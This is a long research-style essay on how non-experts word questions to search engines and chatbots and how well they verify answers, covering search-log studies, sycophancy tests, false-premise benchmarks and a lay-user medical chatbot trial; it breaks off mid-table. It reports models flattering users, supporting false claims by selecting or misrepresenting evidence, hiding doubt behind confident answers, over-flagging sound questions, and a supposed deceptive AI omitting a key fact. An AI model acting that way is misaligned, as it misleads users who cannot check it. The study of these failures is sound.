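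Langston and Graesser had 32 undergraduates use the program for half an hour. Half had to design a new instrument with a low pitch and a pure tone, which required understanding how an instrument's physical features affect its sound. The other half had to choose six types of woodwind for a band to play at a New Year's Eve party, which required knowing only what the instruments looked and sounded like.

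Both groups asked many questions, averaging 135 an hour. That was about five times the rate with a human tutor, though the program let them do nothing but ask questions. The designers asked more and more about causes as the session went on, while the people assembling a band asked hardly any causal questions, even though these were only two clicks away.

The second group chose sensibly, because their task didn't require knowing about causes. But the tenant thinks her task is to find out whether 8 percent is fair, so she would probably choose menu items about local rents. A menu can save people from having to invent questions, but they still choose from it based on what they think the problem is.

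The menu also depended on other people's knowledge. The researchers had analysed what there was to know about woodwinds and prepared about 500 screens of information before anyone asked a question. A chatbot can write a list of questions about any subject in seconds, but nobody has checked that the list includes the important ones.

### Teaching people to ask

Training is another way to improve people's questions. *When Knowledge Isn't Power* (Sullins, Acuff and colleagues, 2018) tested whether 25 minutes of training is enough. Participants read a passage about earthquakes or heart disease one sentence at a time, typed any questions they had, and took a multiple-choice test. One group then watched an animated teacher explain the difference between deep and shallow questions to two animated students, who practised both kinds on science texts. This group also occasionally wrote their own questions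 and got feedback from the experimenter. A control group spent the same time playing a picture-labelling game. Everyone then repeated the reading task with the other passage.

The trained group asked more deep questions than the control group, by 2.56 standard deviations, which is a very large difference for an educational experiment. They also scored higher on the test about the passage. People who had done poorly on a general knowledge quiz seemed to benefit most, gaining about two letter grades, while the more knowledgeable hardly improved. But that contrast narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), and fewer than 50 people took part. The less knowledgeable group also scored well above the more knowledgeable one, 80 percent to 62, which is surprising enough that it needs to be replicated.

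Graesser and Person cite work by several groups, including Alison King's, in which students understood and remembered technical material better after learning to ask good questions. Sullins and colleagues cite a 1996 review by Rosenshine, Meister and Chapman as evidence that asking good questions improves comprehension and memory in children and adults. But they note that, according to the review, designing prompts to get people to ask particular kinds of questions was still something of an art.

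Sullins and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which students listened to a recorded lesson that posed a deep question before each main point. Those students learned more than others who talked with a computer tutor. A non-expert might therefore benefit from good questions they couldn't have come up with themselves.

These results are about learning from correct material. A person checking an AI's answer needs questions that help distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, and deep questions don't always do that. "How does a rent review clause work?" is a deep question, but the chatbot could explain the clause perfectly and still misjudge the April letter. "Which form did my landlord have to use?" is shallow, because the whole answer is "Form 4", but that answer decides the case. A course that taught the tenant to ask more "how" and "why" questions would probably help her understand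 housing law, but it might not lead her to the one fact she is missing.

The size of the training effect partly reflects how Sullins and colleagues measured it. They taught people to write a certain kind of question and counted questions of that kind a few minutes later. That shows people can quickly learn a question's form. To show that training improves verification, researchers would have to give people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and see whether the trained group became better at telling them apart.

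### "What have I not asked?"

Some questions seem to need no knowledge of the subject. "What have I not asked that I should have?" can be asked about a lease, a tumour or a computer program. It easily meets Willard-Kyle's standard, since a non-expert can be fairly sure that it has an answer.

It is a good question for elicitation. If the tenant has described the April letter, a competent chatbot may well tell her to check whether the landlord used the official form. She then has to recognise that this matters, which is easier than thinking of it herself. But her account limits how good the reply can be. If she has mentioned only the size of the increase, the chatbot has little to work with unless it asks her for more, as a librarian would.

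The same question is a poor check on an answer. A chatbot that has confused the two rules will probably repeat the mistake in its list of unasked questions. It might suggest that she look up local rents, ask about the tribunal's deadlines and keep records of her payments. A chatbot with the right answer might give the same sensible advice, so the list does little to show whether her answer is right. A deceptive AI could leave out the item about the form, and she wouldn't notice.

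She can do better by asking "what if" and "why not" questions, which are among Graesser and Person's deep categories, about the answer itself. "What would have to be different about my case for the increase not to apply?" is just as general, but it asks for conditions she can compare with her own facts. Suppose the chatbot has told her that the increase stands, and now replies that it would not apply if the landlord had failed to use Form 4. She can see that the letter in front of her isn't a Form 4, so she finds the mistake by using something she knows better than the chatbot does, as happened in her own case.

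How well this works depends on whether the chatbot, which missed the rule in its answer, mentions it when she asks for conditions. It may, because listing exceptions is a different task from giving a verdict. But if it mentions only the date of the notice, she will check the letter, see that the date is in April, and conclude that she owes the money.

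## How experts and novices word their queries

The tenant might type "landlord put rent up by letter", while a solicitor would type "Form 4 notice rent review clause transitional rules". Researchers compared queries like these for decades before chatbots existed. Early search engines mostly matched the words in a query to the words on a page, so someone who didn't know a field's vocabulary could miss the right page.

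### Search logs from four fields

White, Dumais and Teevan (2009), in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, analysed 90 million search sessions in medicine, finance, law and computer science. The logs held no job titles, so the researchers inferred expertise from the sites people visited. As *Exploiting Health Related Features to Infer User Expertise in the Medical Domain* (Palotti, Hanbury and Müller, 2014) explains, the researchers counted people as medical experts if their searches led to PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and as computer scientists if their searches led to the ACM Digital Library, a collection of computing research.

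Experts wrote longer queries than novices and, according to a summary in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025), were 50 percent more likely to use terms from a specialist vocabulary. The two groups also visited different sites, stayed on pages for different lengths of time and differed in how often their searches succeeded. A 2012 patent by the same three researchers, *Domain expertise determination*, adds that experts have longer sessions and follow more branches, and that one person often searches differently inside and outside their own field.

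*On the impact of domain expertise on query formulation, relevance assessment* (Tamine and Chouquet, 2016) summarises a study by Bhavnani of five experts at finding health information and four at shopping online. All nine did both kinds of search. When the shopping experts looked for a camera, they went from reviews to comparisons to discounts. People searching outside their field started from a general search engine and usually ended up with something irrelevant. If these nine are typical, being good at searching in one field doesn't carry over to another.

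The method White and colleagues used to identify experts is open to doubt. Palotti and colleagues call it a weak premise for medicine, because an estimated one third of PubMed's users are laypeople and because PubMed matters more to medical researchers than to practising doctors. The method is also partly circular, because people classed as experts for visiting research sites will by definition visit more of them, and anyone looking for research papers will tend to use technical words. Researchers also can't tell from a log of clicks whether the searcher ended up believing something true.

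Palotti and colleagues avoided the circularity by comparing two search engines, one for patients and one for medical professionals. They trained a program to predict from a person's queries which engine the person had used. Guessing "professional" every time would have been right for 75 percent of people. A program that used only the length of the queries was right for 76 percent, and one that also used their medical content was right for 88 percent. So experts can be identified mainly by their choice of words, though some of that difference may reflect patients and doctors looking for different things.

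### Knowing the subject and knowing how to search

People who know a subject well have usually had more practice at searching it, so the effects of knowledge and practice can't be separated using the logs. *The effects of domain knowledge on search tactic formulation* (Wildemuth, 2004) came closer by following 77 medical students as they learned. The students used a database to answer six microbiology problems on three occasions over nine months. At first they tended to add and remove concepts as they searched. By the end they more often added several at once, or just a few useful ones. Differences in talent can't explain the change, since the students were the same throughout, but practice with the database might.

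Tamine and Chouquet asked medical experts and novices to write queries for the same clinical cases. The two groups chose different words even though they were looking for the same thing. They also disagreed about which documents were relevant, and people with similar levels of expertise disagreed with each other. In sandwiching experiments, a different expert might therefore have marked the non-experts' conclusions differently.

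A 2017 study by Liu and Wacholder most clearly separates the effects of subject knowledge and search experience. It compared four groups with different combinations of the two, all of whom could use a standard list of medical terms while searching. Subject experts with little search experience had the highest precision, which is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and people with neither subject knowledge nor search experience had the lowest. A list of official terms apparently helps most when the user already knows which of them fit.

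Search skill does matter. In *Exploring search behaviour across expertise levels*, Russell-Rose and Svarre (2026) compared 14 professional searchers with 15 master's students of information technology on tasks about digital health. Neither group consisted of doctors, so the comparison mostly reflects search skill. The professionals were more precise and more efficient. The students rewrote their queries more often and more heavily, and used more unsuitable keywords, particularly with a graphical tool that let them move search terms around on the screen. That tool found more of the relevant documents than the ordinary form did, but also more irrelevant ones.

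None of these studies shows what would happen if a novice could use an expert's query. Kiseleva, Montes García and colleagues (2015) came close to testing this in *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome*. They gave 29 people with some programming background questions about Java and JavaScript, such as whether a static method in Java can be overridden. For each question, they supplied the search query and the same ten results in shuffled order, so participants only had to choose a page that answered the question. On average, five of the ten pages did.

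People who had scored higher on the Java test still chose correct pages more often. Those with lower scores relied more on pages near the top of the list, although the order was random. So at least part of the experts' advantage comes from recognising a good answer, and supplying a good query doesn't remove that part. Some of the experts will already have known the answer, which makes it easy to recognise. But a few people who did very badly on the test also chose many correct pages. Kiseleva and colleagues suggest that they understood enough to recognise an answer they could not have produced, as the tenant hopes to do.

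### Thirty minutes with the whole web

Results on GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, suggest that non-experts face obstacles beyond wording and search skill. Rein and colleagues published the set in 2024, with questions that specialists had written to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled non-experts scored 34 percent after spending over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access. People who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field scored 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding questions they later recognised as flawed.

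Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent right. If we assume people either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the non-experts knew about 12 percent of the answers and the experts about 53 percent. So for questions like these, access to information does very little to make up for not knowing the subject.

The question-writers were trying to write questions that web searches couldn't answer, though, so GPQA makes ordinary questions look harder than they are. For example, Shelter's page answers the tenant's question in a few sentences once she finds it. The result also doesn't show where the non-experts failed. They could paste the full text of each question into a search box, so they may have found useful pages but not understood them, which would fit what Kiseleva and colleagues saw with programmers.

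### How beliefs get into a query

A query also reflects what its author already believes. Someone who thinks coffee is bad for them might search for "caffeine health risks" and find a page of risks. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this effect, with 9,906 people in total.

The researchers first asked 768 people for their views on six topics, including caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms were neutral. The share that leaned one way ranged from 9 percent for crime to 34 percent for the economic effects of the coronavirus. People's views correlated only weakly with the direction of their terms (0.13 to 0.24). The correlation was higher, at 0.34,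 when another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of that group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

Leung and Urminsky tested whether the wording of a search changes what people believe by assigning search terms at random. For example, some participants searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of their assigned terms on all six topics, by 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) to 1.39 (nuclear energy). In a further test on caffeine, the difference disappeared when everyone saw the same results regardless of their assigned term. This indicates that the search results changed people's opinions, rather than the wording alone.

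Slanted queries had a similar effect with a chatbot. In another study, 774 people read a reply from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to one of two opposing queries. The replies acknowledged the other side; the one about caffeine's benefits, for example, warned about insomnia and a fast heartbeat. The two groups' opinions still differed by about half a standard deviation on gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. Compared with Google's effect, the difference was much smaller for nuclear energy, about the same for gas prices and larger for crime.

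The effect can also extend to decisions. In a laboratory, 346 Dutch undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Fifty-two percent of those who had searched for benefits took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36 percent of those who had searched for risks.

Most people don't choose search terms as slanted as the ones in these experiments. When 751 people searched for the health effects of caffeine, half used their own terms and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those using their own terms, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference after it. Among those using the balanced term, it still predicted a 0.55-point difference. The direction of the search term accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64, so wording explains a small part of why people kept their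 opinions after searching.

Having people run a second search made no difference to the slant, though only 130 people took part in that study. Asking people beforehand to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs worked better. Even with this explicit prompt, the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks fell by only about half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

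Changing the answers was easier than changing the users. In the last study, 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental ability. One version gave the most relevant answer to the query, and the other gave several perspectives within the same word limit. People who got the broader answers came away with more positive views of ageing minds, and found the replies just as useful and relevant. But Leung and Urminsky did not measure whether those views were more accurate. A balanced reply suits a topic with evidence on both sides, but the tenant either owes the increase or doesn't, and getting both perspectives from a chatbot would not help her find out which.

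Aslett and colleagues did compare beliefs with the truth in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*, 2024). In five experiments, searching online to check a false news article made people more likely to believe it. The effect came mainly from people whose searches returned low-quality sources, which was more likely when they copied the article's headline or web address into the search box. A false story often has distinctive phrases, and other pages that use those phrases often repeat the story.

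Anyone who checks an AI's answer by pasting a sentence from it into a search engine or a second chatbot takes a similar risk. The tenant could paste "a rent increase stands if notice came before 1 May" and find many pages that seem to support it, because the sentence is true of Form 4 notices. She would do better to describe her own letter and ask what effect it had.

### Educated prompts and educated replies

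Vocabulary should matter less with a chatbot than with an older search engine, because a language model can connect "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction". But the model can also infer from the wording whether the user is probably an expert or a novice, much as Palotti and colleagues' program did, and may adjust its reply to suit.

For the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use AI, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million consumer conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from November 2025. Claude then estimated how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the user's prompts and, separately, the replies. Country averages of the two estimates correlated at above 0.92, and Anthropic found the same across US states.

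This comparison is between places, so it is weak evidence about what happens when two people ask the same question in different words. Averaging over a whole country removes most of the variation between individuals, so the correlation within single conversations could be much lower. People in poorer countries also use Claude more for coursework, while people in richer ones use it more for work and personal matters. If a region had many engineers, they would send difficult prompts and get difficult replies even if Claude didn't respond to the style of a prompt.

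A more sophisticated reply isn't necessarily more accurate. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded at 66 percent of tasks that required a college degree and 70 percent of those that required less than a high school education. The college-level tasks were probably harder for Claude, so these figures don't show that educated wording reduces accuracy. To find out whether plain wording does, researchers would have to ask the same questions in both styles, with the same facts, and grade the replies. The facts need to match because lay users often leave out medical details that a doctor would mention, which is a separate problem from wording.

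### Does asking neutrally help?

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call *sycophancy*. The obvious remedy is not to reveal one's beliefs. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, using about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge whose truth was already documented.

They put each claim to the models in five ways. The neutral version asked, for example, whether the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile (it lies to the west). The next mentioned having heard that it does, and the third called this widely accepted and asked for more evidence. The fourth requested an article confirming it, and the last simply demanded a report. A second AI then judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, and its judgements matched those of human annotators well. The results for Google's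 Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, were:

| Wording | False claims it disagreed with | True claims it agreed with | Correct on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 84.0% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Mild belief | 79.2% | 84.0% | 80.7% |
| Firm belief | 76.4% | 86.1% | 80.2% |
| Request for an article | 70.3% | 88.9% | 78.6% |
| Demand for a report | 58.8% | 91.4% | 73.9% |

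With neutral wording, the model challenged more false claims but was less likely to confirm true ones. Over the first three rows these changes almost cancel out, and accuracy falls by only one point. A user who casually mentions a belief therefore loses little on average, but the loss falls on users whose belief is wrong, who most need a correction.

For verification, it is more useful to compare how much each reply should change the user's mind. Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If we count every reply that didn't challenge a false claim as agreement, then by Bayes' rule the claim has an 83 percent chance of being true when the model agrees after a neutral question, but only 69 percent when it agrees after a demand for a report. If we count every reply that didn't support a true claim as disagreement, the model is right 81 percent of the time when it objects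 to a neutral question and 87 percent when it objects to a demand. So agreement with a leading query is weak evidence, but a user has more reason to listen when the chatbot contradicts them despite the leading wording.

In the last two rows, a model that writes the report may be following an instruction rather than accepting the claim, but a reader who finds the report later can't tell the difference. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two smaller models had supported false claims. In 57 percent of them, the model had expressed doubt while reasoning, but the final answers tended to be coherent and confident. In 43 percent, it had selected or misrepresented evidence to fit the claim. The tests date from around December 2025, and newer models may resist leading questions better.

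A question can be both neutral and narrow, such as "does an ordinary letter count as notice?" An open question gives a chatbot more room to say something wrong. In a test of five chatbots on health topics, summarised in BMJ (2026), half of all replies were problematic. Highly problematic replies were significantly more common than expected by chance when prompts were open-ended, and less common when they were closed.

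Telling the chatbot to be impartial is less reliable than wording the question impartially. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had models judge between two parties, one of whom was the user. Instructing the small model Qwen2.5-7B to ignore which party was the user, or not to be sycophantic, had little effect, and it still strongly favoured the user. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, most such instructions reduced the bias slightly, but "don't be sycophantic" made the model favour the other party instead. A user who added that line to a prompt would not know which way the answer leaned.

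### Premises the user doesn't notice

People can leave an assumption out of a question only if they know they are making it. A patient who asks in a neutral tone how to recover faster from bladder surgery may not realise that there are other treatments. The tenant also makes an assumption without realising it when she writes that her landlord "gave notice in April".

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied questions of this kind, beginning with 25 real ones from a cancer charity's website. Three specialist physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The best model, GPT-4-Turbo, averaged 4.13 out of 5, against 3.20 for the licensed social workers who originally replied. But the physicians noticed that the models often answered a question without correcting a mistake in it. For example, one patient's mother had advanced lymphoma, and her companions had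 told her that no treatment would be given. The model explained what to expect from palliative care without mentioning that lymphoma is sometimes curable even at that stage.

To measure the problem, the researchers collected 994 common myths about cancer and had AI models turn them into detailed patient questions. They kept questions that a model had failed to correct, and physicians then checked that each contained a false premise and that the correction was medically sound, which left 585 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, fully correcting 27 percent of the premises, while GPT-4o corrected 6 percent. The selection makes these scores lower than they would be on ordinary questions, particularly for GPT-4o, which had already got about half of the candidate questions wrong. Still, GPT-4-Turbo corrected only 15 percent, which shows that a model can give patients good medical information and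 miss what is wrong with their questions.

In a later version of the paper, Zhu and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and none corrected more than 43 percent. Adding an automatically optimized warning to the prompt raised the score to 80 percent. But the warned models also wrongly reported false premises in 41 percent of 150 questions that physicians had confirmed were sound, and their performance on other medical tests fell by a tenth. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) makes a similar criticism, stating in its subtitle that weak checking of premises makes question answering worse in general.

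Such a warning is less useful when false premises are rare. Suppose one patient question in ten contains a false premise, and the model still corrects 80 percent of false premises and objects to 41 percent of sound questions. Out of 1,000 questions, it would correct 80 false premises and object to 369 sound questions, so only about 18 percent of its objections would be right. The patient would then have to decide which objections to believe without the medical knowledge that would have prevented the false premise.

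## What lay users lost when they consulted medical chatbots

The patient questions in *Cancer-Myth* were detailed, and physicians judged the replies. A person at home with a headache may type a single line and has to judge the reply alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the same medical cases to large language models (LLMs) and to members of the public who could consult those models. They reported the results in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

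### Ten cases and four groups

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each played the patient in up to two of ten written cases. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The descriptions also covered the patient's daily life and medical history, in more detail than the case required, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

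Participants then said which health service the patient needed, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to an ambulance. They also named every medical condition they considered relevant to that choice.

Three doctors revised each case until they agreed on the right service. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed conditions that could explain the symptoms, and the researchers merged their lists. Participants got credit if at least one condition they named was on the merged list, and wrong ones didn't lower their score.

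The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Those with a chatbot had to consult it at least once per case and could ask it as much as they liked. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group produced 600 answers. To test the models without a user, the researchers also gave each one the full text of every case and the same two questions, 60 times per case.

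### Where the right answer disappeared

On its own, GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition 94.7 percent of the time. When people described the same cases to it, it did so in 65.7 percent of conversations. Fewer than 34.5 percent of its users' final answers included one. The other two models show a similar decline:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
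| Model named one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

GPT-4o's score fell by 29 points when a user described the case. The model was the same, so the drop comes from what users told it and asked it, and from how it interpreted messages less complete than a doctor's write-up. The request probably mattered too, because without a user the model was told to name every relevant condition, while a user might ask only whether to go to hospital and get a reply that named none. The drop is mostly a failure of elicitation, which better questions could reduce.

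At least another 31 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer, as many users left out a relevant condition that was on their screen. Suppose better questions had led GPT-4o to name a relevant condition 94.7 percent of the time. If users had still included the same share of those conditions in their final answers, only about half of the answers would have contained one. The estimate is rough, since some users may have named a condition they already knew, but it suggests that fuller descriptions and better opening questions would have recovered only part of the loss.

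Users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were on the doctors' list. Users' final answers named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were right. A GPT-4o user who copied down everything it suggested would have scored 65.7 percent. This is a *deference baseline*, the accuracy a person would reach by accepting every answer the AI gives. The scoring favours this strategy, because someone who copies a whole list gets credit without working out which condition is likely.

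Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, but its users named slightly fewer relevant conditions on average. The margins of error overlap, so the lower average may be due to chance, but seeing a relevant condition more often evidently didn't help users much.

People did better at choosing a service, but across all four groups they chose correctly only 43 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. They tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. Deferring to the model would have helped less here, because GPT-4o alone chose the wrong service about a third of the time.

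### What users left out

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers closely read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One person with the gallstones case never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

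The sample had only 30 transcripts, so the true share of incomplete openings could be anywhere from about 36 to 70 percent. But the overall losses don't depend on this sample, because the researchers used a program to search all 1,800 conversations for the names of conditions.

Like the tenant with her letter, these users had the decisive facts in front of them and didn't know which ones were decisive.

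Two people given the headache case sent GPT-4o very similar messages and got opposite advice. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care, which was the correct advice because the case described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, while the statistician Thomas Lumley (2026) points to the missing detail and adds that doctors, like lawyers and plumbers, have to learn what to ask non-specialists. GPT-4o still had enough information to be cautious with the first person, since the doctors' list for this case included meningitis.

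Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" Like a slanted search term, a closed question directs the reply towards one possibility. The models also made mistakes that can't be blamed on the users' wording. In two conversations, the model focused its reply on a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it first answered correctly, then added wrong answers after the user gave more details, so telling a chatbot more doesn't always improve its answer. In at least one conversation, about kidney stone pain, the user did notice that the model had misread the symptoms and corrected it.

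Some users asked the right question and got no answer. Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, had two experts rate 12 of the trial's longest conversations using a scale from medical school admissions. The models rarely asked targeted questions, which left users to organise the conversation themselves. One user reported months of abdominal pain and recent vomiting, then asked how urgent it was and whether they needed to be seen that day. The chatbot replied that it couldn't find any relevant information. The user asked again, pointing out that the chatbot had called the vomiting concerning, but still got no answer. Conversations like this may be overrepresented among the longest ones, since people keep typing when a chatbot hasn't helped.

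### Why users passed over right answers

Another conversation that Amelung and colleagues reproduce shows how a user can miss an answer on the screen. The patient is a new mother who is exhausted, pale and out of breath, and has almost fainted. This is evidently the anaemia case, one of the ten. The chatbot first brought up angina and heart attacks. When the user asked for all the conditions that could cause the symptoms, it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar, without indicating which fitted best.

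It would have helped to ask a follow-up question, such as which of the four would explain being both pale and breathless, and what would rule out the others. Better questions could therefore also recover some of the answers that users saw and left out, but only for users who realise that the list needs narrowing and can follow the explanation.

Lay readers may also find it hard to tell a strong medical answer from a weak one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT the most accurate and least potentially harmful. The laypeople rated all three favourably and saw little difference. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Ten mostly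 young laypeople can't represent the public, but their ratings are consistent with how Bean and colleagues' participants used the chatbots' suggestions.

When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, two seem to have judged the model as they would a person. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The other apparently held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. This is close to a discriminating question, because a correct suggestion is more likely than a wrong one to fit a symptom the model hadn't been given. But until the user reveals that symptom, the model's suggestions are based on an incomplete description.

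Participants tended to be more confident about the urgency of a case when they were right. But people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, even though they had done worse at identifying conditions.

### Search engines, exams and simulated patients

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers included a relevant condition, just under half of the control group's did. The control group was also more likely to name the conditions that the doctors had flagged as dangerous to miss. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a service.

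Lack of medical training can't fully explain the chatbot users' results, because the control group had no more of it. The trial doesn't show why the control group did better. Health websites may have helped by describing the typical symptoms of each condition, which readers can compare with the case, while a bare list of names from a chatbot gives them little to compare. People who choose their own source can also pick one they know how to use. The cases all involved common conditions, however, and a search engine may be less helpful with rare ones.

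The models' exam results would not have predicted any of this. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard test based on medical licensing exams. In all 30 combinations of model and case, the model did better on these questions than its users did at naming conditions. In several, the model scored above 80 percent while its users scored below 20 percent.

Simulated patients also predicted people's results poorly. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge and consult each of the three models. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the human users did. Across the ten cases, their scores were unrelated to people's scores for naming conditions and only weakly related for choosing a service. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of case and model,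 the simulated users chose the right service either every time or never.

An AI told to act like a layperson probably still uses its medical knowledge when deciding which symptoms to mention. For the same reason, researchers who test oversight methods on simulated non-experts could conclude that a method works when real people would fail with it.

### Newer models

Newer models know more medicine than the three in the trial, which are long out of date, but lack of knowledge explains little of the loss in naming conditions. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7 percent of the time on its own, so perfect knowledge could add only about five points. To close the gap, a newer model would have to get more information from users or make its best suggestion easier to recognise. More knowledge could help with choosing a service, where GPT-4o had more room for improvement.

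A test from July 2026 suggests that newer models do ask questions, though often too late. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent scripted messages from four imaginary patients to recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 8 of the 12 conversations, the model asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in its first reply. But in 9 of the 12, it gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything. One patient opened with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and later said they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which can make vomiting an emergency. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. A patient who didn't see the connection could have read the advice about bland food and left the chat without mentioning their diabetes.

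The models corrected 8 of the 9 unsafe plans that patients stated, such as trying to sleep it off. The test used only four scripts and no lay users, so it can't show how often real people would come to harm. But it does suggest that users still have to volunteer some facts without knowing that they matter.

A GP who worked on the 2026 trial argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer chatbots point to the same problems. The best known tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to the summary in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the researchers collected 960 responses to variations on 60 cases written by clinicians. The system recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52 percent of emergencies. Hua and colleagues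 add that when family or friends in the description played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

According to Pulse Today, OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Test format does affect some models' results. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested six frontier models with the original prompts, and 81.8 percent of their answers fell within the accepted range. Changing the format lowered Claude Opus's score by 9.2 points and GPT-5.3 Instant's by 7.5, but changed the scores of three other models by less than one point. None of these tests involved lay users, so they measure the quality of the models' advice but not how much of it people would lose.

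### Real patients

Bean and colleagues' participants weren't ill. They earned £2.25 for taking part and had less reason to read carefully than someone worried about their own headache. A real patient can also answer follow-up questions that a written case doesn't cover. But doctors had written the participants a description that contained the important symptoms, which a real patient may never have noticed.

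In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found users giving incomplete context and asking leading questions. The conversations contain about 25,000 user messages, or just over two each, so a chatbot has few chances to ask about missing details.

Studies with patients have so far measured other things. In one, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a diagnostic chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors monitored the conversations and received the transcripts, so this result shows what a chatbot can pass on to a doctor, not what a patient would conclude alone. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI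 for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people prepared for clinic visits with one of three versions of an agent in the Google Health App. Since everyone had a chatbot, the study can't show whether they would have done better with a search engine.

None of this later work compares lay users' conclusions with the answers the same model gives alone, so it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed. A much larger trial in China was designed to make that comparison. The clinical trials site Syfrah (2025) lists 6,360 participants. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either a search engine or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each person read one of 48 short cases, guessed at the cause and the urgency without help, and then answered again after using the assigned tool. Comparing the two answers separates what people already knew from what they learned with the tool, which Bean and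 colleagues' design couldn't do. The researchers also tested the models alone, along with 33 experienced physicians. They finished collecting data in July 2025, but the trial's entry, last updated that November, gives no results.

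## Interviews that draw out the real question

Many people in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues left out an important symptom, and the chatbots rarely asked about it. Librarians are taught to expect such omissions, to assume that a person's first question may not be the real one, and to find out more before searching. They call this conversation a *reference interview*, and they were studying it long before computers could conduct one.

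### Four levels of need

The best-known account dates from 1968. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, calls the interview one of the most complex acts of human communication, because the enquirer has to describe "not something he knows, but rather something he does not know". Taylor describes four levels that a need passes through on its way to the desk. If the tenant went to a library, they might look like this:

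| Level | Taylor's description | The tenant |
|---|---|---|
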